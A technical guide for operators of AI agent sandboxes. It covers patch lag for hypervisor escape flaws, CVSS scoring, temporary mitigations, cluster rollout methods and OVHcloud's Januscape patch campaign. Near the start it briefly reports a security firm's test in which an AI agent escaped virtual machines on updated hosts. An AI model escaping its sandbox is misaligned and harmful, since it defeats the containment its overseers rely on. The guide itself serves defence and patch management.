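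Version lists in news reports can also be wrong. An early notice on Root.cz listed 7.3.5, 6.18.64 and 6.12.118 as vulnerable, but these are the first fixed versions. An operator who copied that list into a scanner would have flagged the repaired hosts and passed the vulnerable ones.

A host with every update from its distribution can still lack a fix that exists upstream. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an August 2026 test of an AI agent. The agent locked up an outdated host and escaped from a virtual machine on a fully updated Debian 12 host and from one running the latest QEMU. It failed to escape from Firecracker.

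### Fixes that leave something open

In 2022, kernel developers introduced CVE-2026-99312 in an incomplete fix for another nested virtualisation flaw, CVE-2022-3344. The fix reached Linux 6.1, and developers backported it to 5.15.81 and 6.0.11. TecAdmin lists Ubuntu 20.04 and older as unaffected.

An operator who installed the 2022 fix within a week would have recorded a short lag and closed the entry, but the hosts then carried the flaw introduced by that fix for about four years. The fix was still worth installing, since the 2022 flaw was real too. But a short lag shows only that the operator quickly installed what was available, so the record for a flaw should stay linked to any later CVE in the same code.

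Sometimes a fix is known to be incomplete almost at once. The NoisyTCP fix needed a second change for Arm and POWER processors, according to the Linux support company TuxCare, which TecAdmin cites. TecAdmin therefore recommends the newest kernel that a distribution offers over the first fixed one. PwnEscape may also need a second change, since Tsirkin plans a follow-up to his fix. Operators who measure the delay should count up to the day the last known part of the fix is running. If a follow-up appears, they should reopen the entry and add the extra days.

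### The age of a pin and the fixes it misses

A sandbox product that pins its engine adds a delay that no distribution tracker shows. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov dated these pins. The table gives their findings, except their figure for E2B's pin, which needs correcting.

| Product | How it gets its engine | Age of the pin | Known fixes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Version fixed in an installation script | 471 days | CVE-2026-27211 for 90 days, CVE-2026-45782 for 7 days |
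| E2B, run by the operator | Default version in the source code | At most 121 days | CVE-2026-5747 for 44 days |
| E2B, hosted | Chosen by E2B | Unknown | Unknown |
| microsandbox | Version fixed in each release | Changes every one to three months | None known |
| gVisor | Rolling releases from the project itself | Near zero | None known |
| Daytona | runc supplied with Docker | Follows Docker | None known |

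The developers of arrakis pinned Cloud Hypervisor to version 44.0 on 4 February 2025 and had not changed it 471 days later, by which time Cloud Hypervisor had put out 12 more releases. The delay for a particular flaw is shorter than the age of the pin because it starts only when the fix comes out. For the first 381 days, arrakis missed no fix that had a CVE. Then Cloud Hypervisor fixed CVE-2026-27211, which leaks host data, on 20 February 2026, and CVE-2026-45782, the disk flaw that could lead to a full escape, on 14 May.

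The age of a pinned version is still worth recording as an early warning. A product that has not changed its engine version for a year probably has no routine for updating it, and its users will wait when an urgent fix arrives. Cloud Hypervisor published each of these fixes on the same day as its advisory, so the delay came entirely from arrakis.

gVisor had almost no lag because the product and the engine are the same project. Anyone who installs from its rolling channel gets a fix as soon as there is a release. The operator still has to install the release and restart the sandboxes, and the near-zero figure doesn't include either wait. microsandbox updates regularly, but libkrun has no CVEs to measure a lag against.

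Anyone calculating the lag first needs to establish where the host's copy of the program comes from. Daytona's instructions tell users to install Docker's version of runc, which had the fixes of November 2025. In an earlier version of their study, Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed that Daytona used Ubuntu's own runc package and concluded that its users would never get those fixes. On hosts that did use Ubuntu 24.04's package, an older flaw, CVE-2024-45310, had also been open for more than 625 days.

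Isolation strength does not predict the lag either. arrakis runs microVMs and had the oldest pin, while Daytona shares the host kernel with its containers and was up to date.

### Why E2B's 399 days cannot be right

Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that the default Firecracker version for people who run E2B on their own servers had not changed for 399 days. They date that default to 17 April 2025 and identify it as an E2B build of Firecracker 1.14.1. But Firecracker's *Releases* dates 1.14.1 to 20 January 2026, and AWS named it as a new, fixed version in a bulletin three days later. Even version 1.12.0 had not come out in April 2025. E2B's public repository for these builds did not exist then either, since its *fc-versions* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, gives its creation date as 7 December 2025.

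The figure of 399 days implies that the measurement was made on 21 May 2026, when a build of 1.14.1 could have been at most 121 days old. The stated pin date may be a year too early, which would make the pin 34 days old, but that is a guess.

The error does not affect the more serious finding. The two researchers found no sign of the fix for CVE-2026-5747 in E2B's default build 44 days after Firecracker released it. It is less certain whether E2B's users were exposed, because the flaw is in Firecracker's support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices. That support has always been optional, and an operator has to turn it on when starting Firecracker. NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.14.4* describes a change that makes the PCI code reject device set-up steps in the wrong order.

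Andronchik and Lokhmakov also could not confirm that the E2B build had the fix for the jailer flaw, CVE-2026-1386. A build based on 1.14.1 should include it, since that release fixed the flaw.

Nothing public shows which Firecracker version E2B's hosted service runs. According to E2B's *fc-versions*, its engineers give a new build to some hosted users, then to all of them, and change the public default only once the build has proved stable. Hosted customers may therefore have a fix before people who run E2B themselves, but they have to ask E2B to confirm that they have it.

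### Counting exposed host-days

Lag applies to a single host. To compare whole rollouts, an operator can add up the days each host spent without the fix, which gives the number of exposed host-days.

Suppose 1,000 hosts wait eight days for a package, as Ubuntu users had already done for CVE-2026-99312 by 25 November. The operator then patches them evenly over seven days. Every host is exposed during the wait, which gives 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 host-days. During the rollout the average host waits half of the seven days, which adds 1,000 × 7 / 2 = 3,500. The total is 11,500. In general:

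exposed host-days = hosts × (days of waiting + days of rollout / 2)

A day less of waiting therefore saves 1,000 host-days here, and a day less of rollout saves 500.

| Change | Exposed host-days | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,500 | |
| Halve the rollout to 3.5 days | 9,750 | 15% fewer |
| Halve the wait for a package to 4 days | 7,500 | 35% fewer |
| Build the fixed kernel from source within 2 days | 5,500 | 52% fewer |
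| Block the flaw with a setting on every host after 1 day | 1,000 | 91% fewer |
| Overlook 20 hosts until day 75 | 12,770 | 11% more |

Blocking the flaw with a setting saves the most time, but only when a setting can make the faulty code unreachable, as turning off nested virtualisation did for Januscape and CVE-2026-99312. Building a kernel from source saves the next most, but the operator then has to do the testing that the distribution would have done, and a faulty kernel could take down the whole cluster. Halving the rollout time saves the least in this example, although most operators can do it without anyone else's help.

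Halving the rollout time reduces exposure more than halving the wait for a fix only when the rollout takes more than twice as long as the wait. gVisor users on the rolling channel barely wait, so nearly all their exposure comes from installation and restarts. If a product holds back a fix for 90 days, as arrakis did, its users would accumulate 93,500 host-days of exposure on 1,000 hosts, and halving the rollout time would cut that by less than 2%. They would gain far more by changing the pinned version themselves.

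Even with the overlooked hosts counted, half of all hosts have the fix after about eleven and a half days, so the typical lag barely changes. But those hosts raise the risk, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable host. An operator should therefore report the date the last host started running the fix as well as the total.

The total should include only hosts on which a guest can reach the flaw. For CVE-2026-99312, that excludes Intel hosts and AMD hosts with nested virtualisation off. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 hosts have AMD processors and nested virtualisation on. If the operator patches hosts in random order, these 200 accumulate 2,300 host-days. If it patches them first, they are finished 1.4 days into the rollout and accumulate 1,740 host-days, 24% fewer with no extra work.

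A count of host-days gives every day equal weight, although the danger rises once someone publishes a working exploit. An operator can keep two totals, one from the publication of the fix and one from the publication of an exploit. Neither total gives the probability of attack, because nobody knows how many attackers try a given flaw on a given day.

Researchers studied this exposure before AI sandboxes were common. The 2021 paper on HyperTP, an academic system, counts exposure from the moment someone identifies a flaw, so it includes the period when the flaw is still secret, which patch lag leaves out. HyperTP temporarily moves a server's guests to a different hypervisor, for example from Xen to KVM, until the first one has a patch. This would reduce exposure during the wait for a patch but would not speed up the rollout. The approach suits few sandbox clusters, because Firecracker runs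 only on KVM and the operator would have to keep a second, tested system ready.

### Figures to ask a provider for

Providers often promise to install critical updates within a set number of days. The promise means little without a start date. An operator who installs every package within seven days of its release could still have the 11,500 exposed host-days of the example, and 8,000 of them would fall before the promised period begins. A customer or auditor can ask for figures that leave less room:

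1. For each of the last five flaws that a guest could have used against its host, the dates on which the fix became public, a fixed package or product version became available, and the first, the middle and the last host were running it.
2. The share of hosts on each kernel and VMM version today, taken from running systems and not from lists of installed packages.
3. The age of each pinned component, the number of releases since, and the name of the person or automatic process that updates it.
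4. The age of the oldest VMM process still running, since it shows how long a guest can stay on old code.
5. The number of hosts that missed the last rollout, how long they stayed vulnerable, and how the provider found them.
6. The exposed host-days for the last serious flaw, with the rule for deciding which hosts to count.
7. Every known fix that the provider, its distribution or its product vendor has decided not to install, with the reason.

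TecAdmin reports that DigitalOcean had already patched its own hosts against CVE-2026-99312. A customer would also want the dates, because DigitalOcean received the report of the flaw and could prepare before other providers knew about it. A fast patch in that case is weak evidence of how quickly DigitalOcean patches a flaw that someone else announces, so question 1 covers five flaws.

A provider may refuse to name the versions it runs because an attacker could use the list to pick an exploit. That is a fair reason not to publish the answer to question 2, but the dates of past rollouts reveal much less. The provider can also let an independent auditor see the current versions and publish only the delays. A provider that cannot produce the dates probably doesn't record when its hosts restart, in which case it doesn't know its own patch lag.

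## Judging a new advisory and applying temporary measures

An operator with a thousand hosts cannot reboot them all for every advisory, and most advisories don't call for it. Five questions, taken in this order, show which ones do:

1. Is the faulty component on any host, and can a guest reach it in the configuration that is running now?
2. What must an attacker already hold inside the guest?
3. What does a successful attack give: a crash, leaked data, control of the VMM process, or control of the host kernel?
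4. Does a fixed version exist, and has anyone published a working exploit?
5. Who else has guests on the same hosts?

The first question comes first because an operator can answer it in minutes using the inventory and a few commands, and if the answer is no, the urgent work is over. An operator who cannot answer a question within about an hour should assume the worse answer and correct it later.

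Some vendors do part of this work for their users. *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)*, from the hosting control panel company VirtFusion, lists three conditions that must all hold for a host to be exposed: the kernel contains the faulty code (introduced around version 5.9), guests can use nested virtualisation, and an untrusted person has root in a guest. Intel hosts are exposed only if a fourth condition also holds. The page also says that the flaw does not affect VirtFusion's own control server, so readers can avoid updating the wrong machine.

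### CVE-2026-5747 on a Firecracker host

AWS published CVE-2026-5747 on 7 April 2026. The flaw is in Firecracker's PCI transport, an optional way of connecting devices. The example host in the inventory runs Firecracker 1.14.1 and gives every agent root in its microVM. The inventory still lists this flaw as "to check" for that host.

AWS lists Firecracker versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0 as affected on both x86 and Arm processors, so a host running one of them has the vulnerable component. A guest can reach the vulnerable code only if the operator starts Firecracker with `--enable-pci`. Without it, Firecracker uses the older MMIO transport, which does not have the flaw. The operator should check the start options of the running VMM processes, which Linux shows in `/proc/PID/cmdline`, because a guest that started before a configuration change keeps its old options. A snapshot also holds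 device state, so the operator should separately test which transport a guest uses when it resumes from a snapshot taken with PCI on.

A distribution's security tracker may not show whether an operator is exposed. Red Hat correctly states that the flaw affects none of its supported products, but an operator who downloaded Firecracker from the project and runs it on a Red Hat host could still be exposed. Likewise, AWS's statement that no AWS service is affected does not cover copies of Firecracker that operators run themselves.

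If PCI is on, the attacker also needs root in the guest. That would be an obstacle on a server where users have ordinary accounts, but AI sandboxes often run the agent's code as root. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that arrakis and microsandbox do this by default. Neither product uses Firecracker, so they are evidence only of how common the practice is. On a Firecracker host that runs agents as ordinary users, an attacker would first have to exploit something in the guest to get root.

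With root, the attacker can crash the VMM. Running code on the host requires extra conditions, and AWS gives a custom guest kernel and certain snapshot configurations as examples. Both are often routine in an AI sandbox. The operator of a microVM always chooses the guest's kernel, and some operators, like E2B, build their own. An agent with root may also be able to load its own code into that kernel. Many sandbox services resume guests from snapshots because that is faster than booting. AWS does not explain in the bulletin which kernels or snapshot settings matter, so an operator who uses a custom kernel or snapshots should assume that an attacker can meet the conditions.

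A VMM crash ends only the attacker's own guest, since each guest has its own VMM, and an agent can usually end its own sandbox anyway. Code execution gives the attacker control of the VMM process, which the jailer confines on the example host. In the self-hosted version of E2B that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, Firecracker ran as root on the host, so the same flaw would give an attacker much more access.

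AWS released fixes in Firecracker 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. It names no fixed release in the 1.13 series, so users of that series have to move to a newer one, and anyone with a modified copy has to add the fix themselves. MITRE's *Out-of-bounds Write in Firecracker virtio-pci Transport* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public CVE register, includes a CISA assessment from 8 April. CISA knew of no exploitation and did not think attackers could automate the attack, but rated the technical impact as total. It did so less than a day after the flaw became public, so operators who read the assessment later should check whether an exploit has appeared since.

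The operator of the example host can upgrade in the normal cycle if PCI is off. If it is on, the operator should treat the flaw as a possible escape, and more urgently if the host serves several customers. AWS's workaround is to remove the PCI option, which slows disk and network traffic. Like a new version of Firecracker, the workaround protects only guests that start afterwards. Once the fix exists, the workaround therefore saves no restarts, only the time needed to test the new version. Since 1.14.4 is a small step from 1.14.1, most operators would do better to go straight to the fix.

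### Why severity scores disagree

Most advisories include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A formula calculates the score from an assessor's answers to fixed questions, such as where the attack starts, how complex it is, what privileges it needs and how much harm it does. Two versions of the system are in use. According to MITRE, AWS scored CVE-2026-5747 at 7.5 under version 3.1 and 8.7 under version 4.0, rating the attack as complex and as needing high privileges in both. An operator who sorts advisories by score should therefore compare scores only within one version.

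The published number describes the flaw in general. CVSS rules tell assessors to assume that a necessary option is on, so 7.5 overstates the danger to a host without PCI. For an AI sandbox with PCI on, it can understate the danger, because AWS's answers treat root as something that the attacker must first obtain and, presumably, treat the extra conditions as hard to meet. An operator can change those answers and run the version 3.1 formula again:

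| Assumption about the sandbox | Score for CVE-2026-5747 |
|---|---|
| Root is hard to get and the extra conditions are rare (as published) | 7.5 |
| Every agent already has root | 8.1 |
| Every agent already has root, and the kernel or snapshot conditions are normal | 9.3 |

The last row is a cautious reading, since AWS has not defined the conditions. It gives the flaw the same score that PwnEscape received from the kernel's own CVE team, 9.3. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave PwnEscape 8.8 because, according to iTnews, they assumed that the attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. Cybernews reports that the kernel team assumed no privileges and low complexity. Changing the privileges required from "none" to "low" in the formula accounts for the whole gap between 9.3 and 8.8. Clubic describes the attacker as having high privileges in the guest, which would give 8.2. All three readings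 have the same practical result when agents have root, because the attacker then has whatever privileges the flaw requires.

An operator should also avoid rating PwnEscape as less serious because of the setup in Yibelo's demonstration. According to iTnews, he ran Firecracker as root and without the jailer, which is not how production systems should run it. But the exploit read and changed the host kernel's memory, and the jailer relies on that kernel. A jailed VMM would have made this exploit less useful, but an operator should not assume that it would stop a different one.

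GitHub issued two scores for CVE-2026-27211 in Cloud Hypervisor, 7.2 and 9.1, which differ only in whether they treat the attack as local or network-based. Both are defensible, since the attacker is a program inside a guest, which is local, but in a public cloud that program's owner may be a stranger who rented the guest over the internet. The difference hardly matters to a sandbox operator, because the untrusted code is already in the guest. Wiz's *CVE-2026-27211* lists a third score, 10.0 under CVSS 3.1, and attributes it to NVD.

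The facts behind the scores are more useful. NVD's *CVE-2026-27211 Detail* explains that a guest could read files from the host through Cloud Hypervisor versions 34.0 to 50.0. The guest's disk has to be a raw image that the guest can write to or that came from an untrusted source. Trusted, read-only images are not affected. A guest can trigger the leak by restarting itself, without any action by the management software. It can obtain only files that the Cloud Hypervisor process may read. In arrakis, version 44.0 ran as root, so a guest whose disk met the conditions could have read almost any file on the host. An operator who had given each VMM its own unprivileged account could have rated the same flaw much lower.

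### What temporary measures stop and break

A temporary measure is worth applying if it takes effect sooner than the fix or causes less disruption. The decision often depends on whether the measure needs a restart.

| Measure | What it stops | What it breaks | Restart needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the faulty option | Attacks through that option | The feature, or some speed | The VMM of each running guest |
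| Turn off nested virtualisation | Januscape, Zapscape and CVE-2026-99312 | Guests that run their own virtual machines | The host, in most cases |
| Filter guests' traffic on the host | Packets that the filter recognises | Any legitimate traffic that looks the same | None |
| Move risky work to unaffected processors | Flaws specific to one kind of processor | Existing snapshots, and sometimes the agents' software | Each guest that moves |
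| Refuse new untrusted work | Attackers who do not yet have a guest | Service to new users | None |
| Stop running agents | Attackers who already have a guest | Unfinished work | Each guest |

Some measures reduce the harm without blocking the attack. For CVE-2026-27211, NVD suggests turning on Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process limit which files it can open, and running Cloud Hypervisor with fewer privileges. A guest could still obtain any file the process needs, but if the operator writes the rules tightly, that may be little more than the guest's own disk.

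Turning off nested virtualisation blocks a family of flaws, but it is slow if the host has to reboot. For CVE-2026-99312, the flaw on AMD hosts, Root.cz notes that both the setting and a new kernel require a restart. The setting is therefore useful only until a fixed kernel exists, after which the operator should install the kernel instead. On systems that load KVM as a separate module, an operator can reload the module with the new setting, but only once no guest is running on the host. Ubuntu warns that the change might disrupt legitimate work, and some providers cannot make it. OVHcloud, a French cloud company, ruled it out for Januscape partly because its live migration depends on nested virtualisation (Levrard, 2026, *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign*).

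Moving work to a different processor helps when a flaw is specific to one design. Claranet (2026), a company that runs servers for other businesses, confirms that Januscape does not affect Arm hosts, and CVE-2026-99312 does not affect Intel ones. Agents' programs can move from AMD to Intel unchanged, but a snapshot taken on one will often not resume on the other. Moving from x86 to Arm also requires new guest images and exposes the operator to flaws such as ITScape, which affects only Arm. The operator needs spare hosts of the right kind before the advisory arrives. Changing processors does not avoid PwnEscape, which is in ordinary network code.

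Refusing new work and stopping agents are the crudest measures, and the only ones an operator can use before anyone has explained the flaw. When Vercel's chief executive announced a "KVM zero day" in early October, outsiders did not know enough to write a filter or pick a setting. Refusing new sandboxes takes effect at once and loses no work, but it does not stop an attacker who already has a guest. It is also the first step in draining a host, so the effort is still useful if a reboot follows. An operator can refuse selectively, for example by accepting the organisation's own scheduled jobs but turning away new accounts or agents that read arbitrary web pages.

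Stopping agents removes the exposure that other temporary measures leave, but it disrupts work the most. Taking a snapshot first preserves the work, but it also preserves any hostile program in the guest's memory, so the operator should resume snapshotted guests only on hosts that have the fix. Neither stopping agents nor taking snapshots helps if an attacker has already escaped the guest.

### Hetzner's filter and Netcup's reboots

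Two hosting companies responded differently to PwnEscape, according to Clubic, which cites the German news site Heise. Netcup began rebooting its virtualisation servers to apply the fix, while Hetzner first applied a temporary protection based on eBPF, the current form of the kernel's BPF feature. At that time, nobody had publicly established any malicious use of the flaw on production systems.

A filter of this kind suits PwnEscape because the attack has to arrive as packets that the host can inspect. It needs no reboot, so a provider can protect many customers' long-running servers without interrupting them. But the faulty code stays in the kernel, and the protection depends on how well the filter's author understands the flaw. Gerke reports that Tsirkin plans to follow his kernel fix with a fuller check, so a filter based on the first published attack may miss a variation. An overly strict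 filter can also drop legitimate traffic. Hetzner needed staff who could write and test such a program within days.

Netcup's reboots interrupted customers but removed the known flaw. For a sandbox cluster, the choice between rebooting and applying a filter depends mostly on how long its sandboxes run. If none runs for more than an hour, a host that stops accepting new work will be empty within an hour, so a filter has almost no benefit. A filter is worth the effort if agents keep their sandboxes for weeks, or if the distribution has no fixed kernel, as was the case for Ubuntu users at the end of October.

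Operators who cannot write a filter can instead start new guests without a network card, so those guests cannot send the packets. This will break agents that install packages or call outside services, but agents that only process files they receive at the start will keep working.

### Confirming that a measure works

A temporary measure can fail without anyone noticing, as happened with Januscape. Users of Talos Linux followed the common advice to add a kernel option that turns off nested virtualisation. According to Cozystack, the option had no effect on hosts that started through systemd-boot, as physical servers with modern firmware usually do. On those hosts the kernel's options are part of a signed image, and Talos drops any that an operator adds. KVM is also built into the Talos kernel, so module settings and run-time changes don't work either. An operator who checked only the configuration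 file would have thought these hosts were protected.

The check therefore has to read the state of the running system, on every host:

- For nested virtualisation, read the parameter file of the loaded KVM module. Ubuntu's command looks for both the Intel and the AMD file, and one of them will normally be missing.
- For a VMM option, read the start options of every VMM process. Guests that started before the change will still show the old ones.
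- For a traffic filter, confirm that it covers every guest's network interface, including those that the host creates later, and that its counters rise when a test guest sends a harmless packet of the kind it should block. A reboot clears a loaded eBPF program, so the host has to load it again before it starts any guest.

If someone has published a program that only crashes the host, the operator can run it on an isolated spare machine, first without the measure and then with it. Levrard writes that OVHcloud's test crashed an unpatched host in about two minutes. If the protected host survives several times as long as the unprotected one, that is good evidence that the measure works, though not proof, because the attack depends on timing. The test also shows whether the attack works in the operator's configuration.

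### When to remove it

Operators can remove a temporary measure from a host once that host is running the fix. It isn't enough that the package has arrived or that most of the cluster has the fix. *CVE-2026-99999*, from the hosting company ITLDC, warns against judging this by the kernel's version number alone. A distribution may have backported the fix into a version that looks too old, and a familiar package name doesn't prove that the fix is active. The operator has to compare the exact package version with the distribution's notice for that CVE, then confirm that the host has booted into the fixed kernel.

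Monitoring rules have to change at the same time. Cozystack notes that after the Talos upgrade, the parameter for nested virtualisation may still read Y, which no longer means that the host is vulnerable to Januscape. An alert on that parameter would then fire on patched hosts, and operators who learn to ignore it will miss it when the next flaw in the shadow MMU appears. Operators who do not need nested virtualisation can avoid this by leaving it off permanently and keeping the alert.

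Some temporary measures are worth keeping for a while after the fix. A PwnEscape filter that causes no trouble could stay until Tsirkin's fuller check is also running. Others should end promptly, because Firecracker's older transport slows every guest and a ban on new users loses business every day. Each measure needs an owner and a review date from the day it starts, or it may remain as a slow setting after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. A measure can also disappear too early, for example when someone rebuilds a host from an image made before the emergency.

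### Decision table

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The component is absent, or the option is off on every running guest and host | Record the reason and upgrade in the normal cycle |
| A guest can reach the flaw, a fix exists, and sandboxes are short-lived | Refuse new work host by host, then install the fix and restart |
| A guest can reach the flaw, a fix exists, and sandboxes run for days or weeks | Apply a measure that needs no restart, then schedule the fix |
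| No fix exists, but a setting blocks the flaw | Change the setting, starting with hosts that several customers share |
| No fix or setting exists, and only one organisation's agents use the hosts | Filter traffic or move the riskiest agents, and refuse work from untrusted sources |
| No fix or setting exists, an exploit is public, and customers share the hosts | Refuse new work and stop untrusted guests until a filter or fix is running |
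| Only an announcement exists, with no component named | Stop accepting untrusted work on shared hosts, and prepare to drain them |

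## Rolling a fix out across a running cluster

Once a fix is on a host's disk, the operator still has to get the host to run it without destroying the work in its sandboxes. The six methods for doing this replace different software, and most work only if the guests can end, pause or move.

### Six ways to get fixed code running

VMM fixes are the easiest to deploy because they need no reboot. The operator installs the new program, points the sandbox service at it and waits for the guests on the old code to end. If a sandbox may live for at most 24 hours, the whole cluster is on the new version a day after the change. Some services keep a pool of started guests so that customers get one immediately, and the operator has to empty that pool too. The same procedure works for gVisor's Sentry, but it doesn't patch KVM or the host's network code.

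Host kernel fixes normally need a reboot, as OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, reminded its members when it announced Januscape. Operators usually drain the host first. They install the new kernel and tell the scheduler, the program that decides where each sandbox runs, to send the host nothing new. When the last sandbox has ended, they reboot the host, check it and put it back into service. A reboot replaces everything on the host, including firmware. No sandbox loses work if the operator waits for the last one to end, but some operators don't wait. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, told its users in *Upcoming Reboots* (2026) that it would reboot one physical machine at a time and that each virtual machine would be down for 15 to 30 minutes.

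Live migration keeps the guest running. The VMM copies the guest's memory to a second host, then copies again whatever the guest changed in the meantime. When little is left, it pauses the guest and sends the remainder along with the processor and device state. A new VMM on the second host then resumes the guest, which now runs on a new host kernel as well. Slides from the cloud company Akamai, which USENIX published in 2026, describe how to do this across a fleet. The operator moves guests to a spare host that already has the new software, then updates the emptied host, which becomes the next spare.

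To live-patch a kernel, the operator loads a module with corrected versions of individual functions, and the kernel redirects calls to them. The kernel switches each thread over only when the thread is not in the middle of an old function, so no guest has to stop. Live patching suits small fixes, such as the single added check that fixed Januscape. A fix that changes the layout of data already in memory is much harder to apply this way.

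An operator can also replace the VMM under a running guest. The old VMM pauses the guest and saves its processor and device state, then a new VMM process takes over the same memory and resumes the guest. Sistare (2021), in *[PATCH V3 07/22] cpr*, proposed code for this to QEMU's developers, and QEMU now treats it as a special kind of migration between two processes on one host. With Firecracker, the operator can get a similar result by taking a snapshot and resuming it under the new version.

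The newest method restarts the host kernel while the guests' memory stays where it is.

| Method | What it replaces | What it leaves unchanged | Effect on running guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New VMM for new sandboxes | VMM, jailer or Sentry | Host kernel, and VMMs already running | None |
| Drain and reboot | All software and firmware on the host | Saved snapshots | None if the operator waits; otherwise they stop |
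| Live migration | Host kernel and VMM, by moving the guest | Guest kernel | Slower for a while, then a short pause |
| Live patching | Single functions in the host kernel | VMM | None |
| New VMM under a running guest | VMM | Host and guest kernels | A short pause |
| Kernel restart with memory kept | Host kernel, and usually the VMM | Firmware and guest kernel | A pause while the new kernel starts |

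### Restarting the kernel while guests stay in memory

Linux has long had kexec, which starts a new kernel from the old one without going through the firmware. It saves minutes on a large server, but according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, it resets devices and keeps no state, so every guest is lost. Two additions to Linux make it possible to keep state. Kexec Handover, added in version 6.16, passes chosen regions of memory to the new kernel. The Live Update Orchestrator, added in 6.19, lets programs on the host choose what to keep.

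Tatashin, in *Live Update Orchestrator*, the kernel's own documentation, describes the procedure. In simplified form, an update goes like this:

1. A program on the host opens a session through `/dev/liveupdate` and registers the open files that represent the guests' memory. The kernel saves most of the necessary information while the guests still run.
2. The VMMs pause their guests and save the processor and device state in memory that the kernel will keep.
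3. The program requests the restart. The kernel freezes the registered files so that nothing can change them. If this fails for any file, the kernel undoes the step and cancels the update, and the host carries on with the old kernel.
4. The new kernel starts without touching the preserved memory.
5. The program asks for its files back, and the VMMs rebuild their guests and resume them.
6. The program ends the session, and the new kernel takes ordinary ownership of everything.

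A failure before the restart does little harm, but a failure afterwards can be serious. If the new kernel cannot recover the state of PCI devices, it has to crash deliberately, because continuing could corrupt memory, according to developers' notes quoted by Duan (2026), in *[Hypervisor Live Update] Notes from July 27, 2026*. The crash would take down every guest on the host. The old and new kernels must also support the same version of the handover format, so an operator has to test each pair of kernels before relying on the method in an emergency.

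The method was still incomplete in late 2026. The orchestrator could preserve memfd, a common kind of shared memory that a VMM can use for its guest. According to All Systems Go!'s *Seamless Upgrades with KHO, LUO, and systemd* (2026), a conference talk given on 1 October, support for KVM and for devices that guests control directly was still to come. Sahu (2026), in *[PATCH v4 00/11] liveupdate*, posted code in July to preserve a newer kind of guest memory. The code records only the type of each virtual machine, so the VMM has to restore the rest. Sahu aimed for Linux 7.3, which came out on 18 October, but it is unclear whether that release included the code.

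Networking is the most important gap in live updates for sandboxes, since each sandbox usually has its own tap device and firewall rules on the host. *Challenges in Preserving Virtual Networking State and dmabuf across Kexec Live Updates* (Zhu, 2026) describes the virtual network as a critical part that a live update does not yet preserve. An operator would have to rebuild each guest's network before resuming it.

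Phoronix's *Linux's Early Boot-Time Physical Memory Allocator Sees Big Speed-Up* describes a patch sent for Linux 7.4 that cuts the worst-case time to recover preserved memory from about 268 seconds to about 50 milliseconds. Without it, guests on a host with badly fragmented memory could have stayed paused for more than four minutes.

Some developers want to avoid the pause. In April, Tatashin (2026), in *[RFC] proposal* suggested that a small "caretaker" program keep the guests' processors running while the kernel restarts. By July he had a prototype in a hardware simulator. OpenNET's *Представлен kmorph для быстрого восстановления после сбоя или обновления ядра Linux* (2026) describes another proposal, in which a spare kernel waits in memory on its own processor core and takes over the machine. Neither is ready for production. The example host in the inventory runs Linux 6.12, which has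 neither Kexec Handover nor the orchestrator, so its operator has to drain it or interrupt its guests.

### OVHcloud's Januscape campaign

The fullest public account of a hypervisor fix under time pressure is OVHcloud's *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patching campaign*, by Levrard, the company's head of information security (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« Nous devrons faire mieux la prochaine fois »*). OVHcloud had tens of thousands of hosts running about a million virtual machines. Some were cheap virtual private servers (VPS), several hundred to a host. Others were Public Cloud machines, which are larger, fewer to a host, and more likely to hold databases or other critical systems.

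The alert arrived early in the afternoon of 7 July 2026, the day after the flaw became public. Engineers confirmed that the public exploit crashed an unpatched host. OVHcloud expected someone to publish an exploit that took over the host and considered five responses:

| Option | OVHcloud's decision |
|---|---|
| Wait for official kernel packages | Rejected, because hosts would stay exposed for as long as someone else's schedule required |
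| Live patching | Rejected, because the kernel setting it needs weakens hardening and makes intrusions harder to detect, and a bad patch could destabilise the fleet |
| Turn off nested virtualisation | Rejected, because live migration depended on it and nobody knew which customers used it |
| Live-migrate every guest | Kept for critical machines only, because copying them all would have taken months |
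| Copy the fix into its own kernels and reboot every host | Chosen |

The objection to live patching is a judgement that other operators don't share. A live patch would have protected hosts within hours and left time for an orderly reboot. But OVHcloud had built its kernels without the feature, so it would have had to reboot into a different kernel first.

By the evening, the kernel team had a fixed kernel that the exploit no longer crashed, and the executive committee had approved the rollout in the first region for the next morning. OVHcloud installed the new kernel on all hosts before it began rebooting them, so any host that a customer crashed with the exploit would come back up with the fix. Any operator can do the same, since installing a kernel doesn't interrupt anyone.

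OVHcloud did not ask customers for consent, because scheduling a time with each one would have left most hosts vulnerable for weeks. It started in Sydney, a small region where night falls during European office hours, and finished there on 8 July without incident. The first European VPS hosts followed at 6:30 that evening. OVHcloud generally patched VPS hosts before Public Cloud hosts because VPS customers were the most likely to try the exploit on their own machines, and a crash on a VPS host would affect hundreds of customers. Within Public Cloud, it patched small regions before large ones.

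To limit the damage, reboots paused when 15 hosts were down at once in the largest regions, or five elsewhere, so that technicians could catch up. They also stopped at 6 a.m. or when data centre staff asked. The software that ordered the reboots tried never to reboot two hosts together if they held machines from the same customer project, so that customers who had spread a service over several hosts would lose only part of it at a time. This worked in most cases but not all.

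Several things went wrong:

- In the first European wave, virtual machines stayed off after their hosts had rebooted. Two programs on the host were both trying to manage the guests, and they conflicted. Engineers found the cause the next day and turned one of them off.
- On the second evening, monitoring reported corrupted data on several machines in three clusters. OVHcloud thinks the reboots probably interrupted disk writes. It then gave guests 60 seconds to shut down before forcing them.
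- In Paris, two management services blocked each other for about two hours, until engineers gave them more worker processes.
- At the Canadian site, requests to the management system reached ten times their usual peak and overwhelmed customer support.
- On the first night, 20 to 30 of about 6,000 hosts did not come back by themselves, because of faulty memory, firmware settings or network cards. In the United States, technicians had to remove the small battery on the mainboard of several hosts to get them to start.

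The management services ran on virtual machines, so a careless reboot could have stopped the rollout. OVHcloud live-migrated those machines to patched hosts first, along with more than 4,300 machines for its database service.

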